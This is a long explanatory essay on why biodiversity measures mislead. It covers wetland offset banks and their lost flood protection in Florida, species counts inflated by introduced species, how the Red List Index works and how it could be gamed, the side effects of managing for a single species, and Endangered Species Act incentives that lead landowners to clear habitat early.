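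A 2008 federal rule gave preference to wetland mitigation banks. A bank is a company or public body that restores a large wetland and sells credits to developers who destroy wetlands in the same region. According to Dhond and colleagues, the rule requires permanent legal protection of the land, money set aside for its upkeep, at least five years of monitoring, and the release of credits only as the wetland meets ecological standards. The staged release addresses much of the time lag, because some of the recovery has to happen before the bank can sell credits for it.

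The record is fairly good when measured by area. Nearly all the successes in the global review were wetlands, and all seven of the larger programs that achieved no net loss had measured it in hectares. Maron and her colleagues report that most of the wetland area gained through American mitigation banks probably wouldn't have existed without them. However, the researchers behind that finding couldn't assess the quality of those wetlands, and the global review found that habitat at offset sites tended to be poorer than the habitat developers had destroyed.

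A program can also record no net loss while the surrounding region loses wetland. Between 2001 and 2011, banks in Florida restored 58,575 hectares, yet the state lost a net 5,600 hectares a year. Zu Ermgassen and his co-authors suggest that many losses fell outside the Clean Water Act, which covers only some wetlands, but Florida has its own law that covers the others, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is that Florida's rules encourage banks to improve degraded wetlands rather than create new ones. A bank that removes invasive plants from an existing swamp earns credits without adding any area, and a developer can use those credits to fill another swamp.

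### Where the wetlands went in Florida

Florida's regulators score the ecological and hydrological functions of each wetland and convert the score into credits. Aronoff and Rafey (2023), in *Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets*, studied the resulting market from 1995 onwards. Regulators typically release 15 percent of a wetland bank's credits about once every three years, so a complete project takes around 18 years. A credit has sold for about $88,000 on average, and Aronoff and Rafey estimate that it cost banks about $29,000 to produce.

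The score doesn't count how well a wetland protects nearby buildings from floods. Developers want to build on wetlands close to towns, and banks want cheap land next to existing conservation areas, so trading moved wetlands out of town. Buildings and roads already covered 32.5 percent of the land at the start in the median watershed with heavy wetland development, compared with 3 percent in the median watershed with a bank. Parks have also been placed on remote land, but here the remote hectares allowed developers to fill wetlands near houses.

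Aronoff and Rafey compared flood insurance claims in watersheds that had lost different amounts of wetland, controlling for earlier claims, mapped flood risk and other building. They counted only claims on structures built before 1995, so that new houses on former wetlands wouldn't inflate the result. They estimate that the wetlands lost through trading would have prevented $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion of insured damage. In many watersheds the loss came to a few thousand dollars per credit, but in the worst tenth it was more than $792,000, about nine times the price of the credit.

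Compared with conserving the original wetlands, trading also gave developers and banks a net gain of $2.4 billion between 1995 and 2020. This is more than the estimated flood damage, but other property owners and their insurers paid for the floods, and neither figure includes wildlife. The economists propose charging developers for the expected flood damage in each watershed. In their model, this would have prevented about $1.6 billion of damage and preserved more than two thirds of the private gains. Aronoff calls the charge "an implementable thing" in MIT's *A plan to preserve wetlands without stopping development*.

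The exact figures are uncertain because the model assumes that the same banks would have opened under the tax, and the damage estimate leaves out uninsured buildings. An earlier national study used a different method, and its results would imply more than ten times as much lost flood protection in Florida. The paper discloses that Aronoff's immediate family held investments in two Florida wetland banks during the research. That would be a reason to suspect a result that favored the banks, but the flood findings are unfavorable to them.

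The shift in location also occurs outside Florida. *Spatial Selection Undermines Flood Protection in U.S. Wetland Markets*, a preprint covering 915 markets between 1985 and 2021, estimates that wetlands lost to development provided, on average, about 4.1 times as much downstream flood protection as those created in compensation. Adding flood protection to the score would correct this omission, but developers would still have no reason to preserve whatever the new score left out.

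Some Florida counties now want to create offsets on public land that they have already conserved. EPIC, an environmental policy group, objects in *Why Offsets on Public Lands is a Bad Idea* that such offsets may not be additional, since the counties might have restored the land anyway.

### Would development without offsets be worse?

Bull argues that governments should keep offsets despite these failures. Some development will damage habitat anyway, and the result will almost certainly be worse if nobody has to measure and compensate for the damage. Offsets also make damage expensive, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. Bull cites an estimate that offsets brought in about $11.7 billion for nature in 2022, possibly more than any other private source.

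How convincing this is depends on what would happen without the offsets. Suppose ten projects would each clear 10 hectares without any offset, for a total loss of 100. If each one instead comes with the weak averted-loss offset from the earlier example, the loss falls to 90 hectares, so in this case even a poor offset is better than none. But if the regulator approves two more projects because compensation is promised, the twelve together lose 108 hectares. If offsets replaced 8 of every 10 hectares cleared, it would take 50 projects to lose as much as the original ten would have without offsets. Offsets that make approval easier therefore need to be much more reliable than offsets for development that would have gone ahead anyway.

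The evidence is mixed. Maron and colleagues report that the prospect of paying for offsets has sometimes led developers to avoid damage or cancel projects early. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, wetland area stopped falling after the federal goal and clearer permit rules took effect. One suggested reason is that the rules covered damage that had previously been free, which may have discouraged people from draining wetlands at all. Other policies were changing at the same time, so the study can't show that the offset rules caused the improvement. The study was also the only one of the four landscape-wide evaluations in the global review to find no net loss, which weakens Bull's use of that review as evidence that whole landscapes can achieve it.

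Florida is a harder case for his argument. Before banks existed, regulators there typically refused permits or made developers compensate on site, and Aronoff and Rafey's estimate of the private gains largely measures how much easier it became to build on wetlands. Some of that building was on wetland that would otherwise have been conserved, rather than developed without compensation. Bull's $11.7 billion spending figure doesn't resolve this either, because a developer who pays to protect woodland that was never at risk adds to the total without adding any habitat.

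His case for keeping offsets is strongest where no law would otherwise stop the damage, and where the offset restores habitat instead of protecting what already exists. It is weakest for habitats that nobody knows how to recreate. Maron and her colleagues, who also want to keep offsets, say developers should avoid damaging these habitats altogether. A regulator can enforce this only if it is still willing to refuse a permit when the developer offers to pay.

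## Species counts, introduced species and the Red List Index

An account kept in hectares or habitat units shows little about which species live in a place. Counting species seems more direct, but the count can rise while native species disappear, because people carry species around the world. A longer list is therefore an unreliable sign of a healthier place, though people readily take it as one.

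### What a species count measures

Species richness is the number of species in a place. It doesn't measure abundance (how many individuals of each species there are) or composition (which species they are). It counts an endemic species, which lives in only one area, the same as any other. An introduced or non-native species is one that people have brought outside its natural range. Only a small minority of these spread and do damage, and ecologists call those invasive. *Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement* (Sutherland, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of invasive species at about 4,000 and their cost at roughly $400 billion a year.

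Suppose two lakes have 10 native fish species each, with none in common. Each lake loses 6 of its native species, and anglers stock both lakes with the same 8 introduced species.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Species in each lake | 10 | 12 |
| Species across both lakes | 20 | 16 |
| Native species across both lakes | 20 | 8 |
| Species that the lakes share | 0 | 8 |

Each lake has two more species than before, but the region has four fewer. If the 12 missing natives were endemic to their lakes, the world has 12 fewer, because the introduced fish already lived elsewhere. Local richness can therefore rise everywhere while global richness falls. Temperature is different because if the world warms, the average place must warm too.

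The lakes have also become more alike, a change ecologists call biotic homogenisation. One way to measure it is to divide regional richness by average local richness. For two lakes of equal richness, the ratio is 2 if they have no species in common and 1 if their species lists are identical. Here it falls from 2 (20/10) to about 1.3 (16/12).

### Islands and rivers that gained species

More than 1,400 introduced plant species now grow wild in Hawaii, roughly as many as in the original flora, according to *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026). This has nearly doubled the number of plant species there since people arrived. Meanwhile, the islands have lost about 70 percent of their native land birds and between 65 and 90 percent of their land snail species. Many other islands also have more species than they did before human settlement,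 despite heavy native losses. Yet island endemics account for around three quarters of the extinctions IUCN has documented.

Freshwater fish in the United States changed in a similar way, as people stocked rivers and lakes with the same food and game fish. In 2000 the ecologist Frank Rahel compared the states' current fish lists with those from before European settlement. On average, pairs of states had 15.4 more species in common than before. Eighty-nine pairs that had once shared no species shared about 25. Introductions contributed more to this growing similarity than local extinctions did.

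Some apparent gains in species counts only reflect more searching. Surveys of New York's Oswego River watershed over nine decades recorded newly arrived species such as the round goby, but *Land cover as a driver of fish community changes* attributes the early gains mainly to surveyors finding fish that were already there.

### Is local richness falling?

The world is losing species, but *Global meta-analysis reveals no net change in local-scale plant biodiversity over time* (Vellend, Baeten and colleagues, 2013) found that the average change in plant species richness at the local scale was indistinguishable from zero. The paper pooled 168 studies in which botanists resurveyed the same plots, more than 16,000 in all, after 5 to 261 years. Richness fell by more than 20 percent in 8 percent of the datasets and rose by more than 20 percent in 15 percent.

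In *Assemblage time series reveal biodiversity change but not systematic loss*, Dornelas, Gotelli and colleagues (2014) got the same result from 100 time series that included birds, fish, mammals and invertebrates as well as plants. They also compared each year's species list with the first year's and found changes that counting species would have missed nearly all of. The lists grew less similar in 79 of the 100 series, and on average about 10 percent of the species changed per decade.

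Other ecologists objected that most of the data came from Europe and North America, and that many of the series were too short or began after much of the damage was done. They also thought that gains in plots recovering from fire or logging had masked losses elsewhere. The original researchers accepted that the data were geographically biased, but replied that leaving out the recovering plots would bias the average the other way. More importantly for land managers, Vellend and colleagues themselves say that their result doesn't apply where people have converted the habitat, for example from rainforest to a car park or a single crop.

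Studies that compare disturbed habitats with undisturbed ones give much bleaker results. *A meta-analysis of declines in local species richness from human disturbances* (Murphy and Romanuk, 2013) found 18.3 percent fewer species in disturbed habitats. *The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) used a larger dataset of 1,139 comparisons of local richness from 727 publications. Its estimate works out at about 17 percent fewer species at sites under human pressure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 25 percent.

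These results are compatible with the time series because the two measure different things. Keck and colleagues estimated the effect of pressures such as pollution or farming where they occur, using undisturbed sites to represent what the disturbed sites would have been like otherwise. The time series show the average change at the surveyed sites, whatever the cause, including sites where a pressure eased or new species arrived. More than 95 percent of the studies comparing sites had no measurements from before the disturbance, so if people tend to farm or build on land that already had fewer species, the estimated loss is too large.

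Later evidence mostly suggests that an average near zero hides a lot of change. *Six Decades of Losses and Gains in Alpha Diversity* (Midolo, Clark and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning to estimate trends from nearly 700,000 European vegetation plots. Net change in species richness between 1960 and 2020 was close to zero, but richness generally fell until 1980 and rose after 2000. A government that chose 2000 as its baseline could therefore report a gain that only made up for an earlier loss.

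Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time*, tracked the abundance of individual species at 4,748 sites. The species that were most abundant at the start declined by about 2.7 percent a year on land and 9.5 percent a year at sea. Species richness showed no trend on land and rose at sea. Richness is the number of species present, so a common species can lose most of its population without lowering it, and a newcomer raises it even with only a few individuals. About 70 to 80 percent of the newcomers had disappeared by the last survey.

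Homogenisation is less common than the fish and island cases suggest. Blowes, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization*, examined 525 datasets and most often found no change. On average, the number of species shared by places within a region grew by 0.3 percent a year, mainly in long-term checklists covering large areas. Keck and colleagues likewise found homogenisation at large scales but not in general. The increase Blowes and colleagues found came more from widespread species reaching new sites than from regions losing species, so the two lakes are a worse case than usual. Homogenisation does occur in ordinary farmland, though. *Homogenisation of Vegetation in Irish Semi‐Natural Grasslands* found that the grasslands grew more alike between two surveys, while three measures of diversity showed no significant change.

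### Should introduced species count?

Ecologists disagree about whether the 8 stocked fish belong in the total. Martin Schlaepfer has argued that biodiversity measures should include introduced species, and Chris Thomas has argued that the gains they bring to many regions are real. The UN convention's definition of biodiversity supports their view, since it covers living organisms "from all sources", regardless of origin. Introduced species can also benefit ecosystems. On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, where most native fruit-eating birds have disappeared, introduced birds now spread nearly all the seeds that birds disperse, including those of native plants. An index that excludes introduced species would show no loss if these birds were removed.

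Critics reply that the extra species give a false impression of health. The review *The impacts of biological invasions* describes an "illusion of biodiversity gain", which it calls pseudo-richness. Part of the concern is that an introduced predator may take decades to eliminate its prey, and until then the list includes both. Ecologists call these pending losses an invasion debt. Murphy and Romanuk found 23.7 percent fewer species in invaded habitats, but Vellend and colleagues found only a tendency to decline, not statistically distinguishable from zero, where invasions were the main influence.

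Much of the disagreement disappears once people say what they want the number for. If the goal is a hillside that holds its soil and feeds bees, an introduced clover may do as well as a native one, and leaving it out would understate how well the hillside works. The same clover adds nothing to a measure meant to help prevent extinctions, because it is in no danger. The ratio of local to global habitat from the first section, which gave a square of frog habitat more weight than a square of fox habitat, gives widespread species little weight whether or not they are native. A fish that anglers have put in thousands of lakes would score almost nothing in any of them.

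Schlaepfer and Thomas's case is weaker when the count becomes a target. A manager can't easily bring back a native fish after its spawning stream has gone, but can quickly buy a new species from a hatchery. A native-only count removes that shortcut, although it can reward eradications that harm native species depending on the introduced ones. Publishing separate totals for native and introduced species would meet both camps' needs and let readers see which total had risen.

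### What a biodiversity credit would pay for

The choice of measure has financial consequences when buyers pay for biodiversity credits, which are certificates for a measured gain in biodiversity or, sometimes, for preventing a loss. Unlike offsets, credits are not normally meant to compensate for specific damage. Each scheme has to choose its own measure. In *Global metrics for terrestrial biodiversity*, Burgess, Ali and colleagues list 573 metrics, indicators, indices and data layers. Among those that describe the state of nature, they distinguish measures of intactness, which compare a place with some earlier or undisturbed condition, from measures of significance, which compare how much a gain or loss matters across places.

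Suppose a scheme issued one credit for each percentage point of improvement in a lake. If it measured richness, the owner of either lake in the example would earn 20 credits when the count rose from 10 species to 12. If it instead measured intactness as the share of the original native species still present, the score would fall from 100 to 40 percent and the owner would earn nothing.

Intactness is only a useful measure if the baseline is sensible. If the scheme used the lake's condition on the day of enrolment as its baseline, and the owner enrolled after the stocking, a lake with 4 native and 8 introduced species would initially score as fully intact. Removing the introduced fish would then lower its score. Buyers therefore need to know whether the measure separates native from introduced species and the date of the baseline, neither of which is clear from the name "biodiversity credit".

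### How the Red List Index works

The IUCN Red List avoids the problem of introduced fish because its assessors evaluate each species mainly within its natural range. They assign it a category of extinction risk using numerical criteria, such as population size, rate of decline and area occupied. About 30 percent of assessed species are threatened, according to Sutherland and colleagues.

The Red List Index turns repeated assessments of a group of species, such as all birds, into a trend. Each category has a weight, and

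index = 1 − (sum of the species' weights) / (5 × number of species)

The index is 1 if every species is in the safest category and 0 if all are extinct. The table shows the calculation for an imaginary group of ten species.

| Category | Weight | Species | Weight × species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Near Threatened | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Endangered | 3 | 1 | 3 |
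| Critically Endangered | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Extinct | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 11 |

The result is 1 − 11/50, or 0.78. Assessors leave out species they know too little about, which they label Data Deficient. A change of category counts only if the species' situation has changed. If surveyors find an overlooked colony, the assessors also revise the earlier category, so that better knowledge doesn't look like recovery.

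Each step between neighbouring categories changes the index by the same amount, 0.02 in this example. If the Critically Endangered species dies out, the index drops from 0.78 to 0.76. If one of the Near Threatened species then improves to Least Concern, the index returns to 0.78, even though the group has permanently lost a species.

Because Red List categories are broad, a species can also decline without changing category. A common bird whose numbers fall by 15 percent in ten years will usually stay in Least Concern, so the index is poorly suited to detecting the losses that Xu and colleagues describe.

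### Newton's prediction

Governments had promised to slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010, and conservationists developed indicators, including the Red List Index, to check whether they had. Newton (2011) warned in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* that using the index as a policy target could affect which species receive help. It could also affect how assessors work, which might undermine the Red List itself.

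The arithmetic above shows how the first effect could arise. Suppose an agency can afford either to move two Near Threatened species into Least Concern or to keep one Critically Endangered species alive. The first choice raises the index by 0.04. The second prevents a fall of 0.02, which leaves the index unchanged. An agency judged by the index would choose the first, even if its staff cared more about preventing an extinction.

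The second effect can occur without any change in the wild. If assessors reclassified the Endangered species in the example as Data Deficient, the index would become 1 − 8/45, or 0.82. They could also attribute a real decline to better knowledge and revise the earlier category to match, which would leave the trend flat. Both decisions are sometimes correct, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether assessors made them honestly or to make the index look better.

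Newton's argument is a prediction from Goodhart's law, not a report of manipulation. Klain and Chan (2011), in a short evaluation, called it important cautionary advice, but their endorsement isn't evidence that anyone has distorted an assessment. The Red List also has some protection against manipulation. A Convention on Biological Diversity document describes its criteria as objective, standard and quantitative. Independent reviewers check assessments, and a species normally has to stay clear of the criteria for a higher-risk category for five years before it can move to a lower-risk one, which makes a quick improvement difficult. Conservation charities that raise money for a species may also resist moving it to a safer category, which would counter some of the pressure to show improvement.

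The incentive has probably grown since 2011. indicators.report's *Indicator 86. Red List Index* called it sensible to include the index among the indicators for the UN's development goals because so many people already used it. The index is now one of those indicators and also a headline indicator of the Kunming-Montreal framework. No single government gets much credit or blame for the global figure, so national versions are more exposed to this incentive, especially where the officials who want a good result also employ the experts who supply the data.

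Researchers could test the prediction. If governments were steering money by the index, spending should have shifted toward species close to a category boundary since the index became official. If assessors were under pressure, Data Deficient labels and revisions of past categories should have become more common in countries with national targets than in those without. Jones, Collen and colleagues (2011), in *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators*, called for a better understanding of how indicators respond to changes in policy. Without that understanding, it would be hard to tell whether the index was rising because conservation was working or because people had learned how to raise it.

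## Managing an ecosystem for one species

The Red List Index averages over many species, but much day-to-day management focuses on one. A fishery has a catch limit for anchovy, a hatchery has a quota of young salmon to release, and a water agency has to keep one bird's nests dry. Each of these single-species targets makes somebody responsible for the numbers of one species, while the rest of the ecosystem changes as a side effect.

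### Why managers pick one species

Some single-species targets exist because people want to harvest the species, and others because it may die out. In both cases the species is at least part of the goal. A third kind uses one species as a stand-in for a whole community. An umbrella species needs so much habitat that protecting enough for it should protect many other species too. An indicator species reveals the state of a habitat through its presence or numbers. Managers use an umbrella species to decide what to protect and an indicator species to check the habitat's condition, and they often use the same animal for both.

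Managing an ecosystem for one species affects others through the food web or shared habitat. If hunters remove a predator, its prey may multiply and strip the vegetation, a chain of effects called a trophic cascade. Removing a prey species can starve its predators. Even when two species never meet, managing for one can harm the other if they need different water levels.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

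Macquarie Island lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers brought cats there in the early nineteenth century and rabbits in the 1870s. Springer (2016) reports in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* that by the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year. Tasmania's parks service began a full cat eradication project in 1998 and removed the last cat in 2000. Seabirds benefited quickly, and grey petrels bred on the island that same year after an absence of more than 80 years.

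Rabbits also increased. In *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) estimate that there were fewer than 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s and about 221,600 at the peak in 2005. They grazed many coastal slopes down to bare earth. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blame the removal of the cats.

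Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, replied that a second control on rabbits had failed at almost the same time. Rangers had been infecting rabbits with the Myxoma virus since 1978. Supplies became irregular in 1999, the manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, and the island ran out in 2006. There was also some evidence that the virus was becoming less effective. Dowding and colleagues thought that a run of warm autumns and abundant food after 20 years of regrowth might also have helped the rabbits. They accepted that losing the cats may have contributed, but pointed out that rabbits had been very numerous in the 1970s, when nobody was controlling the cats.

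Bergstrom and colleagues answered in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They reran their models after adding the number of rabbits that rangers had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year. The absence of cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on which population counts they used. They suggested that cats had controlled rabbits poorly in earlier decades because there were still plenty of seabirds for the cats to eat.

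In the rerun models, removing the cats multiplied rabbit numbers by roughly 1.5 to 1.8, whereas Terauds and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of more than sevenfold from the low years to the peak. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over several years and the second uses the highest point. It still suggests that removing the cats caused only part of the rise. Because both controls weakened together, the counts can't show how much each one mattered.

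In 2007, two years before this exchange, the governments of Australia and Tasmania committed A$24.7 million to eradicating the rabbits, rats and mice together. Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010 after helicopters baited about 8 percent of the island. The next year the team released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the rabbits, and spread poison bait over the whole island. Hunters with dogs then found only 13 rabbits, and the parks service declared success in 2014.

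The vegetation has recovered well, but the operation also harmed brown skuas, large native seabirds that hunt and scavenge and had come to rely on rabbits. More than 500 died from eating poisoned carcasses, according to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How the brown skua, a top native predator, is responding to rabbit eradication on Macquarie Island*. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, found that nest density fell from 7.1 to 3.7 per square kilometre in the first three years and then began to recover. The number of chicks per nest dropped from about 1 to as low as 0.38, with little sign of recovery. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* quotes a biologist who says the seabird species that lost birds to the baiting are returning to their former numbers. Both accounts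 could be right, because skuas live long enough for adult numbers to recover while breeding is still poor.

### Forage fish and maximum sustainable yield

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the largest catch that a fishery can take from a stock year after year without running it down. In the simplest model, a stock of size B grows each year by

r × B × (1 − B/K)

where K is the size of the unfished stock and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and also when the sea is nearly full. It peaks at half of K. If K is 1,000,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, the largest sustainable catch is 100,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500,000 tonnes.

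The formula has no term for the animals that eat the fish. This matters most for forage fish, such as anchovy, sardine and herring, which carry energy from plankton to larger fish, seabirds and whales. If the fleet in the example halves its fishing rate from 20 to 10 percent of the stock each year, the stock settles at 750,000 tonnes and the annual catch at 75,000. Predators then have 50 percent more fish to hunt, and the fishery catches 25 percent less.

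*Impacts of Fishing Low-Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems* (Smith et al., 2011) explored this trade-off with more detailed models. It used three types of model to simulate five ecosystems, including the North Sea and the waters off Peru, depleting one forage species at a time while fishing of the other species continued at current rates. Fishing at MSY left a forage stock at about 40 percent of its unfished size and changed the abundance of some other groups of animals by more than 60 percent. Most effects on seabirds and marine mammals were small, but more were negative than positive. Halving the fishing rate greatly reduced the effects and still gave about 80 percent of MSY.

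The effects of depletion differed a great deal between species. Depleting anchovy had large effects off Peru, where it makes up as much as 35 percent of the mass of consumers in the model, but small ones off California and south-eastern Australia. Effects tended to be large when a species was abundant or had many links in the food web. Cutting catches of all forage fish by the same amount would therefore give up food in some places for little benefit.

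Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017), in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?*, argued that models like these generally exaggerate the harm. Forage fish numbers vary widely even without fishing, and the size of the spawning stock poorly predicts the number of young fish. Hilborn and colleagues found little evidence in US fishery records that predators increased faster when forage fish were abundant. Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues (2017) published a rebuttal, *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators*. Even *Impacts of fishing forage fish on the fish that feed on forage fish*, from Sustainable Fisheries UW at Hilborn's own university, calls his analysis relatively simple.

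A later test also supported the critics. Free and co-authors (2021) fitted population models to 45 predator populations and found that only 6 grew faster when their prey was more abundant. They also acknowledge field studies in which fishing reduced the breeding success of seabirds. Both findings can be true because a penguin feeding chicks can't follow fish far from its colony, and the water nearby may be nearly empty even when the total stock is large. Closing the fishing grounds near colonies, as some North Sea countries have done for sand eels, seems to suit that problem better than reducing the catch everywhere.

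### Two birds in the Everglades

The Cape Sable seaside sparrow lives only in the southern Everglades and nests in grass about 15 centimetres above the ground, so high water in spring floods its nests. West of the main channel through Everglades National Park, its numbers fell from about 2,600 in 1992 to a few hundred within three years, after heavy rain and large releases of water through flood gates upstream. In 1999 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the way the Army Corps of Engineers ran those gates threatened the bird's survival. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a listed species, so the Corps began closing several gates for much of the winter and spring.

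Closing the gates kept more water in the marsh to the north. That marsh was an important breeding area for the snail kite, another endangered bird, which feeds almost entirely on apple snails. Kites need flooded marsh, but long periods of deep water kill the shrubs they nest in, and a rapid drop afterwards strands the snails. The kite population fell from more than 3,000 in 1999 to fewer than 1,000 by 2008. The Miccosukee Tribe, which lives in the area, sued over the closures, objecting that the high water was also ruining its tree islands.

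The closures were probably not the main cause of the kite's decline. A severe drought struck in 2000 and 2001, and Lake Okeechobee, once a major breeding site, had deteriorated. Kites have since recovered considerably, helped by a larger South American apple snail that has spread through Florida. The western sparrows have not recovered, even though the gates were closed to protect them.

Much of the conflict came from the canals and levees, which had diverted water away from the eastern side of the park, where it used to flow. Since 2013 engineers have raised parts of the road that blocked the flow. Sending more water east can help both birds, but people following a rule about the sparrow's water level had no reason to look for that solution.

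### Salmon by the million

Governments built many salmon hatcheries on the Pacific coast of North America to make up for dams that had cut fish off from their spawning grounds. Managers can easily count the young fish they release, and these releases can keep catches high. But if the goal is a self-sustaining wild population, running a hatchery is like breeding otters to raise the otter count, as the river authority did in the first section.

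Hatchery tanks protect young fish from predators and floods, so some fish survive that would have died in a river. The fish that do best in tanks may also do worse in the wild. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2007), in *Genetic effects of captive breeding cause a rapid, cumulative fitness decline in the wild*, used DNA to trace the parents of steelhead trout in Oregon's Hood River. They estimated that each generation of captive rearing cut the fish's reproductive success in the wild by about 40 percent. If half the fish spawning in a river have 60 percent of normal reproductive success, the average falls by a fifth, even though the count of spawners may have doubled.

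The loss is not inevitable. Hess and colleagues (2012) followed Chinook salmon in Johnson Creek, Idaho, where the hatchery bred only from wild fish. Fish taken into the hatchery produced more than four times as many returning adults as those left to spawn in the creek, and the researchers detected little harm to the wild population's fitness. The species and the breeding method both differ from those in the Hood River study, so it is hard to tell which explains the different result. Many hatcheries clip a fin on each fish before release, which at least lets managers count wild and hatchery fish separately.

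### Does an umbrella species protect its neighbours?

The umbrella argument assumes that other species live where the umbrella species does, and they often do. Branton and Richardson (2011) pooled studies of umbrella species and found that sites with the umbrella species generally had more other species, and more individuals of them, than sites without it. But a large, undisturbed forest may suit all of these species for the same reasons, so the comparison doesn't show what protecting the umbrella species achieves.

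The argument also requires that a reserve large and safe enough for the umbrella species be large and safe enough for its neighbours. China's giant panda reserves are a good test, because the panda has had more protection than almost any other animal and its numbers have risen. In *Retreat of large carnivores across the giant panda distribution range*, Li and colleagues (2020) found that since the mid-twentieth century leopards had disappeared from 81 percent of the panda reserves and dholes, a kind of wild dog, from 95 percent. Both predators need far more space than a panda, and poachers kill them and their prey. Many smaller forest animals that share the panda's range probably do benefit from its protection, but the rising panda count was a poor indicator of how the large carnivores were faring.

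Managing habitat for an umbrella species protects other species only if the work suits them too. Managers in the western United States sometimes mow sagebrush to improve feeding grounds for the greater sage-grouse, which is often chosen as an umbrella species. Carlisle and colleagues (2018) compared mown and unmown areas in Wyoming before and after the mowing. Brewer's sparrows and sage thrashers, which nest in the shrubs, did not nest in the mown areas. Leaving sagebrush standing for the grouse would have protected all three species.

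The umbrella argument, that protecting one species' habitat also protects the other species living there, is most reliable when protection means preventing the habitat from being cleared. It is weaker the more managers alter the habitat to suit one species, or when the other species face different threats. Choosing several species with different needs would protect more of the others, but it would cost more.

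### When a narrow target is justified

Defenders of single-species targets reply that broader goals are too vague to enforce. A court would struggle to decide whether a marsh is healthy, but it can decide whether an agency is driving a sparrow toward extinction. The sparrow's legal status forced the Corps to change how it ran the gates, which years of general concern about the Everglades had not done. Laws that protect a single species can also turn landowners against it, as the next section discusses.

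The case for hatcheries is strongest when a population is close to extinction. In 1992 a single sockeye salmon returned to Redfish Lake in Idaho, and biologists kept the population alive by breeding the last few fish in captivity. Some loss of fitness was acceptable because the population might have died out without the hatchery. The same reasoning doesn't justify releasing millions of hatchery fish into a river that still has a healthy wild run.

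Waiting for a broader plan can also do harm. When the cat project began on Macquarie Island, there was no method for removing rabbits and rodents from such a large island. If the cats had stayed until the baiting of 2011 and kept killing 60,000 seabirds a year, they would have killed about 660,000 more. The actual toll would have been lower, because fewer seabirds were left by then, but still serious. Bergstrom and colleagues themselves agreed that the cats needed to be removed.

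A narrow target is easiest to defend when the species is in urgent danger, the action addresses a known threat, and the likely side effects are reversible. Someone also has to monitor the other species and have the means to respond. The planners on Macquarie Island knew that rabbits might increase and had budgeted for the Myxoma virus to control them, but they had no other effective method ready when production of the virus stopped.

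## Bounties and land-use penalties that backfire

The Endangered Species Act changed how the Army Corps ran its flood gates in the Everglades, but most listed species depend at least partly on private land. Landowners face restrictions only once a listed animal lives on their land, so those who don't yet have one can avoid the restrictions by making their land unsuitable for it. A wildlife bounty, which pays people for each pest they kill, can encourage people to raise pests because they can earn more that way.

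Both rules tie money to something people can produce, hide or destroy, and they usually know more than the officials about where the animals are or where they came from. These are adversarial failures, although the landowner who clears empty land breaks no law.

### When early felling pays

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, model the choice facing a pine forest owner near a colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers, a protected bird of the south-eastern United States. The owner can fell the trees now or let them grow. If woodpeckers move in first, the owner may have to leave the trees standing. Felling now pays if

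cost of felling early < chance that the birds arrive × chance that officials find them × loss from the restriction

At mid-1990s prices, housing one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in forgone timber. Suppose the birds have a 10 percent chance of arriving, and officials have an 80 percent chance of finding them if they do. An owner who would lose $200,000 then has an expected loss of $16,000, so felling early at a cost of $5,000 makes financial sense. If the owner would lose only $30,000, the expected loss is $2,400 and it is better to wait.

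Felling early often costs landowners little. A purely commercial grower would fell southern pine at about 30 to 35 years anyway. The woodpeckers usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, so they depend on owners who keep trees longer for reasons such as hunting or scenery. These owners can earn more from timber by felling sooner. One of them, Ben Cone, shortened his cutting cycle from 80 years to 40.

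Stricter enforcement can make this problem worse. If officials get better at finding woodpeckers, owners who have them are less likely to get away with killing them, but owners without any have more reason to cut down their trees before the birds arrive.

### Woodpeckers in North Carolina

Lueck and Michael tested their model on 1,199 privately owned forest plots in eastern North Carolina. The US Forest Service surveyed each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners cut the trees on 385 of them in between. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot to measure how likely the birds were to arrive. They controlled for the trees' age, species and value, among other things.

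The estimated probability of felling a 50-year-old stand rose from 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles to 50.9 percent with 171, the average in the Sandhills, where the birds are most numerous. The average age at felling was about three years lower in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think a small number of owners probably made large changes. If a tenth of owners switched from a 70-year to a 40-year cycle, the average would fall by three years.

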